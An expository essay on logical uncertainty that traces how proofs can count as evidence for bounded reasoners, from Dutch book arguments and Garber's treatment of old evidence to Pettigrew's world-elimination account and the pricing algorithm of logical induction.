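# Proofs and Computations as Evidence for Logical Inductors and Other Bounded Reasoners

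## Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation already settles but the reasoner has not worked out. A standard example is whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Anyone with a textbook formula for pi and enough time can find out. Until they do, most people would give each answer a probability of one half, which seems reasonable.

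*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output, for two different reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she has to look at the coin because thinking cannot tell her how it landed. Or the program may compute the parity of a particular digit of pi. Then she has every fact she needs and lacks only time, so thinking alone can and should change her mind. Most practical cases mix the two. An engineer may be unsure both how strong the wind will be and what her own equations imply for a given wind.

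Mathematicians live with logical uncertainty for decades. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed and that by then had a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof. They also admitted that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Standard probability theory can't be used to work out how far they should have raised it, because it leaves no room for uncertainty about such claims.

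### Why standard probability leaves no room for it

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. On the standard Bayesian view, a person's credences should behave like probabilities. Their credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities should add up to 1, and their credence in a claim should equal the sum of their credences in the possibilities where it is true.

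A Bayesian updates on evidence by conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. The reasoner first sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose a fair die has been thrown out of sight and a trustworthy friend reports an even number. The credences in one, three and five drop to zero, while those in two, four and six rise from 1/6 to 1/3. The credence in "even" is now 1, and it stays there because later conditioning only redistributes credence among possibilities that still have some. This permanence is awkward when the evidence is a proof that later turns out to have a gap.

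Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even", and suppose for the moment that φ is true.

1. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every possibility in which A holds.
2. 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, since there is no possibility in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the digit is odd.
3. So Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If the digit is odd, the same three lines apply to "the digit is odd", and Pr(φ) must be 0. Either way, the fifty-fifty answer breaks the rules. The argument doesn't depend on pi, so it covers every theorem of mathematics. This built-in certainty of every logical truth is called logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

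In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace the problem to two rules. The first is that if one claim entails another, you must be at least as confident in the second as in the first, so someone 80% sure of rain must be at least 80% sure of rain or snow. The second is that every tautology gets credence 1. Both rules look harmless in easy cases, but they apply just as strictly when the entailment would take a thousand pages to verify.

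An ideal Bayesian learns nothing from a proof. She was already certain of the theorem, so conditioning on it leaves her probabilities unchanged. Proofs can be evidence only for a bounded reasoner, who has limited time and memory and does not see everything that follows from what she knows.

### Proofs, and what a theory can vouch for

Here, a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a machine must be able to check every step. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a handful of axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. By this principle, if something holds of 0, and holds of the next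 number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number.

Here is a proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2. The notation x′ means the number after x, so 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. One axiom gives x + 0 = x, and another gives x + y′ = (x + y)′. The second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, so 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. A proof of the parity of the 87,653rd digit is the same kind of object but enormously longer.

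The argument of the last section also works with weaker versions of the probability axioms, provided the reasoner is certain of the axioms of logic and arithmetic. These versions require certainty only for tautologies that are true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone, such as "it is raining or it is not". The digit's parity is not such a tautology, but it can be proved from the axioms of logic and arithmetic in a chain of small steps. If the reasoner gives credence 1 to A and to "if A then B", the probability axioms require her to give credence 1 to B. Repeating this down the chain makes her certain of the last line, whether or not she has ever written the chain out, so she cannot be fifty-fifty about the parity.

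Consistency and soundness both matter a great deal in what follows, and people often confuse them. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction stronger than PA's own. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent and therefore useless, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, as PA's are. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The simplest example uses a result of Kurt Gödel's.

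By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as later improved by J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent formal system that can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a statement may still be provable in another system. One example is Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of whole numbers always come down to zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it, so a PA theorem prover will never print it.

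By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore produces a consistent theory, because a contradiction would let PA refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency. The new theory is still wrong, because it proves that some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. It therefore implies that a program searching for such a proof will eventually stop, when the program in fact runs forever. Checking the theory's theorems for contradictions would never reveal this error.

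The distinction affects how Gödel's first theorem is stated. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* separates an easier "semantic" version, which assumes that PA is sound, from Gödel's main result, which doesn't need that assumption.

PA cannot certify its own soundness. A formula in the language of arithmetic can pick out exactly the sentences PA proves, but Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth shows that no formula in that language picks out exactly the true ones. PA therefore has no single sentence meaning "everything PA proves is true". The claim can still be written case by case, as "if PA proves A, then A", but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves such an instance only when it also proves A. Proofs of these instances therefore give no reassurance about PA, and grounds for trusting a theory have to come from outside it.

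### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of such demanding rules of probability is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Suppose a credence of q in a claim makes q dollars a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own credences, that together lose her money however things turn out.

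The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with larger tickets. A woman has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, so she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for one worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $105 to collect $100. She could have predicted the loss, because her credences add up to more than 1. De Finetti's theorem generalises this by showing that any set of credences that breaks the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that credences which obey the axioms are not open to one, given suitable limits on the bets.

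The same reasoning applies to a single logical truth. Say she puts 0.5 on φ, and the digit is in fact even. A bookie buys a $1 ticket on φ from her for 50 cents. She will have to pay out the dollar in every logically possible situation, so her 50-cent loss is as sure, in the theorem's sense, as the $5 loss. (Had the digit been odd, the bookie would have sold her the ticket instead.) The bookie only had to compute a digit of pi, not find a conflict among her opinions. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Full protection from Dutch books therefore requires logical omniscience.

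Losing that bet may not show that someone is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a "sure" loss cannot mean one that somebody could always work out in advance, because no general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth. The entry also describes a person who is forced to quote a price on a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. An intermediate price guarantees that she loses money to a bookie who exploits it. A price of 1 or 0 could happen to be right and lose her nothing, even though her evidence supports something in between.

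If she quotes q on φ to an opponent who knows the digit, she loses 1 − q dollars when φ is true and q dollars when it is false. She gives φ even odds, so her expected loss is 50 cents whatever q she picks. Quoting 0 or 1 only gives her a chance of losing nothing. On that ground alone, the argument requires her to replace her fifty-fifty estimate with a blind guess held at full confidence. Avoiding a certain loss seems to me too weak a reason to do that.

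The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty was entirely general, and proposed counting a situation as possible for a person as long as she does not know it to be false. On this view, a bookie can show that her bets are irrational only if he knows no more than she does, so fifty-fifty odds on the digit become acceptable again.

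Eells objected, as Skipper and Bjerring report, that if the bookie has to share the bettor's blind spots, then no incoherence counts against her as long as she fails to notice it, however glaring. A usable standard has to allow for her not knowing the digit but still count it as a fault when she misses something a minute's thought would reveal. Daniel Garber looked for such a standard by letting people be unsure whether one sentence entails another, and Garrabrant and colleagues look for one by restricting the bookies to strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out.

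### From a proof to the process that delivers it

Under a standard of that kind, a theorem can be new information to a reasoner. But she infers φ from a colleague's manuscript or a line of a program's output, rather than observing its truth directly.

In *Logical Induction*, the evidence comes from a slow "deductive process" that outputs theorems over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines this process as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before, and suggests thinking of it as a theorem prover for some trusted theory. The definition requires only that a program can produce the sequence and that no sentence is ever removed, so the theory need not be trustworthy. A program that prints the theorems of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" meets both conditions. So does a program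 that prints a sentence by mistake and keeps it, or one that leaves out half of what PA proves.

"φ is true" and "the process printed φ" are different claims. If someone has observed only that the process printed φ but conditions on φ being true, she becomes certain of φ, and no later evidence can lower that certainty. What can she infer about φ from the fact that the process printed it, and what must she assume about the process to do so?

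## Updating on a proof by Bayes' theorem

Earlier writers on logical uncertainty mostly did not consider whether the source of a proof might have erred. They supposed that someone had found a correct derivation, then asked how her other credences should change.

I. J. Good observed that people's probabilities change when they think. He called such probabilities "evolving" in 1968, and by 1977 he preferred "dynamic". His favourite example was chess, where the rules settle whether a given position is a win for White, so a player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information there is. She may still put White's chances at 60%, then lower them to 20% after looking two moves further ahead and noticing a threat. Good regarded these figures as real probabilities that could be used for betting and for guiding a chess program's search. He did not give a general rule for calculating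 the new probability from a piece of reasoning.

Leonard Savage, who complained about having to compute a remote digit of pi, wanted the theory to count the effort of thinking like any other disadvantage. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but admitted that he could not show it. One source of trouble is that deciding whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation, which also takes effort.

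In Ian Hacking's reply, only the implications a person knows constrain her credences. She can also know A, know that if A then B, and understand how to infer B from these, yet not know B because she has never put the two together. This blocks the line-by-line argument that she must be certain about the digit of pi.

Once she knows that a sentence is a logical truth, however, Hacking's rule requires her to give it a credence of 1. The rule doesn't require her to be certain of a falsehood that a faulty proof has persuaded her of, because nobody can know a falsehood. This is little help in practice, since the faulty proof looks valid to her. Hacking also pointed out that the betting arguments of the time covered only the credences a person holds at one moment, not how she should revise them when she finds a proof.

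### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newtonian gravity predicts. Later work put the excess at about 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in November 1915. Physicists count the result among the best early evidence for his theory, even though astronomers had already known about the excess for half a century.

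The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians cannot explain how a fact that is already known supports a scientific theory. Let T be general relativity and let E be the excess precession of Mercury's orbit. On the usual Bayesian account, E supports T if Pr(T | E), the probability of T given E, is higher than Pr(T). But if E is already certain, conditioning on it rules out no possibilities, so the two probabilities are equal. By this measure, a fact that everyone already knows cannot support any theory, which is called the problem of old evidence.

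It doesn't help much to say that E was only nearly certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, proves that the gain is then tiny. Since Pr(T) is at least Pr(T and E),

Pr(T | E) − Pr(T) ≤ Pr(T and E)/Pr(E) − Pr(T and E) = Pr(T | E) × Pr(not-E) ≤ Pr(not-E).

If a physicist is 99.9% sure of the excess, becoming certain of it can raise her credence in T by at most 0.001.

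Glymour considered an obvious reply, that in 1915 Einstein learned a fact about his theory, that T implies E, rather than a fact about Mercury. Glymour thought there was something right in this. But an ideal Bayesian would have known all along that T implies E.

### Garber's extra sentences

In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber tried to let a Bayesian learn that one sentence implies another. He gave the reasoner a small language fitted to the problem at hand, instead of credences about everything in one vast language. The small language contains some basic sentences, such as T and E, and every sentence the reasoner can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Garber then added a new basic sentence, "A implies B", for each pair of sentences A and B in the original language.

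Let I be the statement "T implies E". The probability axioms apply to I as if it had no inner structure, just as they do to "it is raining". They therefore don't force its probability to be 0 or 1, even though logic determines whether it is true.

So far I is only a label. Garber gave it some meaning by imposing a condition modelled on the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B:

Pr(A and "A implies B") = Pr(A and B and "A implies B").

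The reasoner thus gives no credence to a situation in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. Garber proved that some probability functions meet this condition while leaving her unsure about implications. He also proved that, in some of them, learning I raises the probability of T even though she was already certain of E.

Suppose that in the autumn of 1915 a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in T. Her credence that T implies the excess is 0.6 given that T is true, and 0.2 given that T is false. She is certain of E, so four situations remain.

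| Situation | Credence before | Credence after learning I |
|---|---|---|
| T is true and implies E | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.43 |
| T is true and does not imply E | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |
| T is false and implies E | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.57 |
| T is false and does not imply E | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |

Her credence in I is 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28. When she learns I, she deletes the two rows where I is false and divides the others by 0.28. This raises her credence in T from 0.2 to 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. If she had instead learned that T does not imply the excess, her credence in T would have fallen to 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11. Her credence in the excess stays at 1 throughout.

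Her credence in I has gone from 0.28 to 1, and it stays at 1 even if a colleague finds a mistake in Einstein's derivation. Einstein and Michele Besso made such a mistake in 1913, when they calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory. They used a wrong value for the Sun's mass and first got about 1,800 seconds of arc per century instead of 18. The physicist could instead add the sentence "Einstein has announced a derivation" to her language and condition on that. She would then need to say how likely such an announcement is when T does not imply E, which Garber's construction leaves out.

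### Where the 0.6 and the 0.2 come from

Learning I raises the probability of T only because the physicist thought I was more likely if T was true than if T was false. If those two probabilities were swapped, learning I would lower the probability of T from 0.2 to about 0.08. Garber's condition allows either choice. When E is certain, the condition doesn't constrain the probability of I at all, because it excludes only situations in which E is false. Ellery Eells and other critics therefore objected that Garber had shown only that a newly found implication can raise the probability of T, not that it should.

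Jeffrey, whose essay appeared in the same volume as Garber's, tried to say when discovering that a theory implies a known fact should raise confidence in the theory. On his account, Newton thought that universal gravitation ought to explain the tides if it was true, and probably would not if it was false. Finding that it did explain them therefore supported the theory. Jeffrey contrasts this with a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light's wavelength as it moves away from a massive body. Nobody would expect that of a true theory of acupuncture. It is more likely that the theory is inconsistent and implies everything, so the discovery counts against it.

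This still left out the fact that people already knew about the tides. Jeffrey conjectured that Newton did not know the details when he framed his theory, but hoped it would imply the truth about them. Let S be the claim that the theory implies some definite account of the tides, and R the claim that it implies the right one. David Lewis gave an argument for someone who is sure of S but not of R. If the theory T is true, everything it implies is true, so Pr(R | T) = 1. Since Pr(R) is below 1, learning R must raise the probability of T.

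John Etchemendy noticed that this doesn't cover a person who is surprised to find that the theory has any bearing on tides. With an improvement by Calvin Normore, the argument needs only two assumptions: learning S alone would not make her more doubtful of T, and she sees some chance that the theory implies a wrong account. Garber's condition makes Pr(T and S) equal to Pr(T and R), because a true theory has no false consequences. Hence

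Pr(T and R) = Pr(T and S) ≥ Pr(T) × Pr(S) > Pr(T) × Pr(R),

and dividing by Pr(R) gives Pr(T | R) > Pr(T). Say T has probability 0.2, S has probability 0.5 whether or not T is true, and R has probability 0.3. Then Pr(T and R) is 0.1, and learning R takes T from 0.2 to a third. The gain depends on the 0.2 that she had set aside for the theory's getting the tides wrong. Jeffrey points out that anyone can cook up a theory that implies a known fact by adding the fact to some pet hypothesis. She is then sure of R from the outset, and finding it "confirmed" adds nothing.

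In 2015 Jan Sprenger instead based the missing likelihoods on how strongly the physicist would have expected E if nobody had yet observed it. In an example with invented numbers, she sets aside what she knows about Mercury, gives T and I a credence of 0.2 each, and treats them as independent. If T is true and implies the excess, the excess is certain. If T is true and does not imply the excess, T probably implies some other figure, which would then be the correct one, so she gives the excess a probability of only 1/6. If T is false, she gives it 1/3, whether or not I holds. She then restores her knowledge of Mercury by conditioning on E. Her credence in T stays at 0.2, but the chance of I is now 0.6 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false, as in the table.

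This makes the 0.6 and the 0.2 look much less arbitrary. But she now has to defend the 1/6 and the 1/3, which describe what she would have thought if she didn't know something she learned as a student. It is hard to see how she could check those figures, or how two physicists could settle a disagreement about them.

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, also in 2015, gave an argument that doesn't need exact figures. They replaced "implies" with "adequately explains", did not require E to be certain, and added a rival theory that might also explain E. They assumed that T is more credible when it alone explains E than when only the rival does or when neither does. They also assumed that when both explain E, T is more credible than when only the rival does, and at least as credible as when neither does. T is therefore at least as credible in any case where it explains E as in any case where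 it doesn't, so learning that T explains E makes T more credible, barring one borderline case. These assumptions are easy to accept, partly because they are close to the conclusion.

All these results compare Pr(T) with the probability of T given that the implication or explanation holds, which is her new credence in T if she becomes certain of what the derivation is supposed to show. Jeffrey knew that people often learn without becoming certain of anything. Earlier in the same essay, he describes someone who hears a recording of Shakespeare and goes from even odds to 90% sure that the reader is John Gielgud rather than Laurence Olivier, though she can't name any sentence about the voice that she now fully believes. He says that conditioning on a sentence is right only if she fully believes it and its relevance to everything else has not changed, and he gives a more general rule for learning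 without certainty. But he treats the implication in Newton's derivation as Garber did.

### Omniscience about everything else

Garber's critics also objected that his reasoner may doubt that T implies E, but must still be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Checking such a truth can take an enormous amount of work, since a truth table for a formula with 30 basic sentences has more than a billion rows. If we excuse her for not seeing what general relativity implies about Mercury, it seems we should also excuse her for failing to check a formula of that size.

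A defender of Garber can answer that a machine could in principle check all such formulas, but not all of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how demanding certainty about arithmetic would be. No arithmetical formula can define a probability function that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, because it would then also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The most natural weakening they find, based on what is provable instead of what is true, allows probabilities that a formula can define but no program can compute. So Garber has some reason to separate what a reasoner must know from what she may doubt, but this doesn't help someone who has only an afternoon to check a billion rows.

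Garber's new sentences also have less content than they seem to. Jeffrey observes that the condition on "A implies B" holds under several readings of "implies", even one on which "A implies B" means only that B is true. The condition also doesn't require the reasoner to recognize that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Garber could add this and other rules, but each would be one more thing the reasoner must never overlook, and enough of them would bring back the omniscience he was trying to avoid.

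### Learning as ruling out worlds

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020), the most developed recent version of Hacking's idea, altogether drops the requirement that a reasoner know every tautology. It starts from "personally possible" worlds. A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence the reasoner has an opinion about, and it stays personally possible for her until something she has experienced or worked out rules it out. Her credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that remain. If they aren't, someone can sell her a set of bets that loses money in every one of those worlds.

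A reasoner can come to follow the ordinary rules of probability gradually, as she discovers how sentences are logically related. Suppose she has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B", but she hasn't looked at C's form. She treats all eight combinations of true and false as possible, so any credences are allowed, even a lower credence in C than in A. When she notices what C says, she rules out the four combinations in which C and "A or B" have different truth values. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in either A or B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

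When she noticed the form of C, she learned something that was not a sentence to which she had already given a credence. Pettigrew argues that an account of logical learning needs this direct removal of worlds as well as sentences of Garber's kind. Without the sentence I, the physicist could only remove the world in which T is true and E is false on learning that T implies E. She was already certain of E, so that world already had zero credence, and removing it would not change her credence in T. If she has the sentence I but doesn't yet grasp what it means, she must first remove the worlds in which T and I are true and E is false, and none of her sentences rules out exactly those worlds. She could add a compound sentence that does, but then she would have to learn what the compound means.

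To update, the reasoner spreads her credence over worlds to match her credences in sentences, deletes the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the rest. Philosophers call this superconditioning. Suppose her credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She then gives weight 2/12 to worlds where both are true, 1/12 to A alone, 6/12 to B alone and 3/12 to neither. If a truth table shows her that A and B are not both true, she deletes the worlds where both are true and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 10/12. Her credences become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Pettigrew shows that if she plans to update in any other way, a bookie can offer her bets before and after the discovery that together lose her money in every world she had thought possible.

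Pettigrew also uses a theorem that Good published in 1967 to answer the worry that this excuses laziness, and the answer bears on Savage's question about the cost of thinking. According to the theorem, a reasoner who will condition on what she learns never expects free information to make her decisions worse. If the information has a cost, she should get it whenever she expects it to improve her decision by more than that cost. Suppose she will win $10 for correctly naming the parity of a remote digit of pi. A guess is worth $5 to her and the right answer $10, so she should compute the digit if that costs less than $5, and may rationally guess if it costs more.

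The same comparison explains why a trained logician has no excuse for doubting that "not (A or B)" implies "not A", though a student in the first week of a logic course might, and why a being that could think without time or effort would have to be logically omniscient. Savage's suspicion of a paradox partly remains, because making the comparison also takes thought. Often several sets of weights match the same credences, and Pettigrew then treats an option as required only if it comes out best on all of them, which adds to the work.

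Good's theorem assumes that the information is correct. If the program that computes the digit is wrong one time in ten, following its answer wins the $10 nine times in ten, so running it is worth only $4 more than guessing.

Pettigrew sets aside how a reasoner comes to rule out a world, and assumes only that learning shrinks the set of worlds she considers possible. In one of the paper's examples, a student learns a logical truth "with certainty" because a tutor says so. The paper also suggests, without relying on the idea, that she might be entitled to rule out a world if she used a reliable process, meaning one that tends to leave the actual world in the set. Such a process can still be wrong. Suppose the tutor misspeaks and tells her that a formula is a tautology when it isn't. She removes every world in which the formula isn't a tautology, including the actual one. If a second tutor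 then convinces her of the truth, she has to remove the remaining worlds too, which leaves her no worlds to assign credence to.

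## How a logical inductor takes in theorems

Pettigrew's reasoner spreads her credence over possible worlds, so she has to rescale it each time she rules one out. Theorems also rule out worlds for Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner, but she assigns a probability to each sentence directly, and the worlds only determine what other people's bets against her might be worth. When a theorem rules out some of the worlds, those bets change in value, and she has to adjust her probabilities because otherwise somebody could keep taking her money.

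### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

The framework treats each sentence as a stock. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for φ is the price at which she will both buy and sell. If she gives φ a probability of 0.75 on day 12, anyone can buy a share from her or sell her one for 75 cents that day. The sequence of daily prices is called a market. A program must be able to compute it, and each price must be a fraction between 0 and 1. These are the only requirements, so the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1 on a given day.

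Garrabrant and colleagues picture a huge spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Writing everything down separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at a glance that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even", but with thirty-seven ones they would have to count. Until the reasoner has counted, her entries in that row are guesses.

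A logical inductor receives theorems through the deductive process, a growing list from which nothing is ever removed. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The list could also be a curated database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. There are no other constraints. Truth tables alone don't rule out "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" both being true, so early on both are true in some plausible worlds. Even "1 + 1 = 2" is false in some plausible worlds until the list contains it or other sentences that imply it by truth tables alone. Garber's reasoner had to be certain of every truth-table truth from the start.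 A logical inductor doesn't, because its prices can violate truth tables on any particular day even though its plausible worlds can't.

The framework also treats a sentence that begins "there is a number such that" as a single unit, with no built-in link to its instances. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that the framework therefore does not specify how "7 has property P" bears on "some number has property P". This is true of the definition, but in practice a list for PA has to include the axioms of first-order logic, so the link between the two sentences is itself a theorem on the list.

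### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell for any prices the reasoner might quote. The program must produce its formula for day n in at most p(n) steps, where p is some fixed polynomial, such as n² or n¹⁰. The time limit therefore grows each day, but not exponentially.

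Some strategies can profit without estimating whether the sentences they trade are true. One compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys a little of the cheaper one and sells the same amount of the other. The two shares have the same value in every plausible world, so the strategy keeps the difference in price.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an order from a trader who knows some arithmetic. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. The trader pays a net $2.47. If the list does not yet settle any of these sentences, there are four kinds of plausible world.

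| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | $4 | +$1.53 |
| True | True | $3 | +$0.53 |
| False | False | −$3 | −$5.47 |
| False | True | −$4 | −$6.47 |

When "1 + 1 = 2" appears on the list, it rules out the last two rows, and the order is sure to gain at least 53 cents. The theorem does not itself change any price, so the reasoner may still be quoting 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", but keeping that price will now cost her money.

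A trader's total holdings, including cash, can be valued on each day in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that it risks a limited sum for unlimited possible winnings. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, offers this criterion as one answer to how a program might form graded expectations about what another program will do when it can read the other's code but is still searching for a proof.

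Suppose a market quotes 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 20. By the end of day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 20 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader is $10 ahead on day 20 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its net worth never falls below −$9.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the price had instead risen to $1 after day 1,000, the trader's gains would have stopped at $500 and it would not have exploited the market.

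The criterion is therefore much weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A reasoner can lose money for a million days and still satisfy it, as long as no trader's winnings grow without bound. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion alone does not determine the price of a sentence on any particular day.

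A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. In a second example from Garrabrant and colleagues, PA can prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Goodstein's theorem gives one such pair, where φ is "every Goodstein sequence reaches zero" and ψ is "some Goodstein sequence stays above zero at every step". Because ψ isn't written as φ with "not" in front, truth tables alone don't show that one of them must hold.

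A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost the full $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least ten of the shares are worth $1 each in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5, even though the list will never show which of the two sentences is true. If the reasoner keeps selling at those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit her.

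### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. Their program has three parts, called TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker.

TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. No general test can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid strategy when it reaches its limit, TradingFirm makes no trade for it that day. The kth trader on the list starts on day k, so TradingFirm handles only n traders on day n.

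Many of these traders are terrible, and one that lost money without limit could cancel out the profits of a good one. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Before each trade, it calculates how much the trader has left in every plausible world and how much the trade would lose there. It then scales the trade down until the trader cannot overspend in any of those worlds. If the trader's unscaled trades would already have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter blocks all its later trades.

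Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so TradingFirm runs every trader with every whole-number budget. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The scaled-down budgets add up to $2, so TradingFirm never loses more than $2 in a plausible world. Suppose trader number 3 exploits the market without ever falling as much as $5 behind. The copy with a $5 budget makes the same trades, and TradingFirm gets 1/256 of its winnings. When that trader is $1 million ahead, TradingFirm is at least $3,904 ahead, even after the other copies' losses, which total at most $2. So if any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too.

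MarketMaker must choose prices at which TradingFirm gains almost nothing. An adjustment rule starts with any prices for the sentences TradingFirm might trade that day. It raises each price by a dollar amount equal to the number of shares TradingFirm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but stops at $0 and $1. If there are k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps each point to a point in the same cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one point where it is.

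At such a point, TradingFirm can buy shares of a sentence only if their price is already $1, because otherwise the rule would raise it. Likewise, it can sell only if the price is already $0. Neither trade can make a profit, and at prices in between TradingFirm doesn't trade, so it cannot gain in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which MarketMaker cannot write down exactly, so it tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which TradingFirm would gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition, so the search always ends. TradingFirm's gains over all days then come to less than $1. It does not exploit the market, and so no polynomial-time trader does.

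*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* gives a shorter version of this argument in terms of wealth. A trader that exploited the market would make up a growing share of the combined trader, which would then exploit the market too. But the prices are set so that the combined trader has almost nothing to gain, so no trader can exploit the market.

Theorems affect the prices only through Budgeter, by changing how much each trader can bet. MarketMaker does not use the list of theorems. It limits TradingFirm's gains in all worlds, including ones the list has already ruled out.

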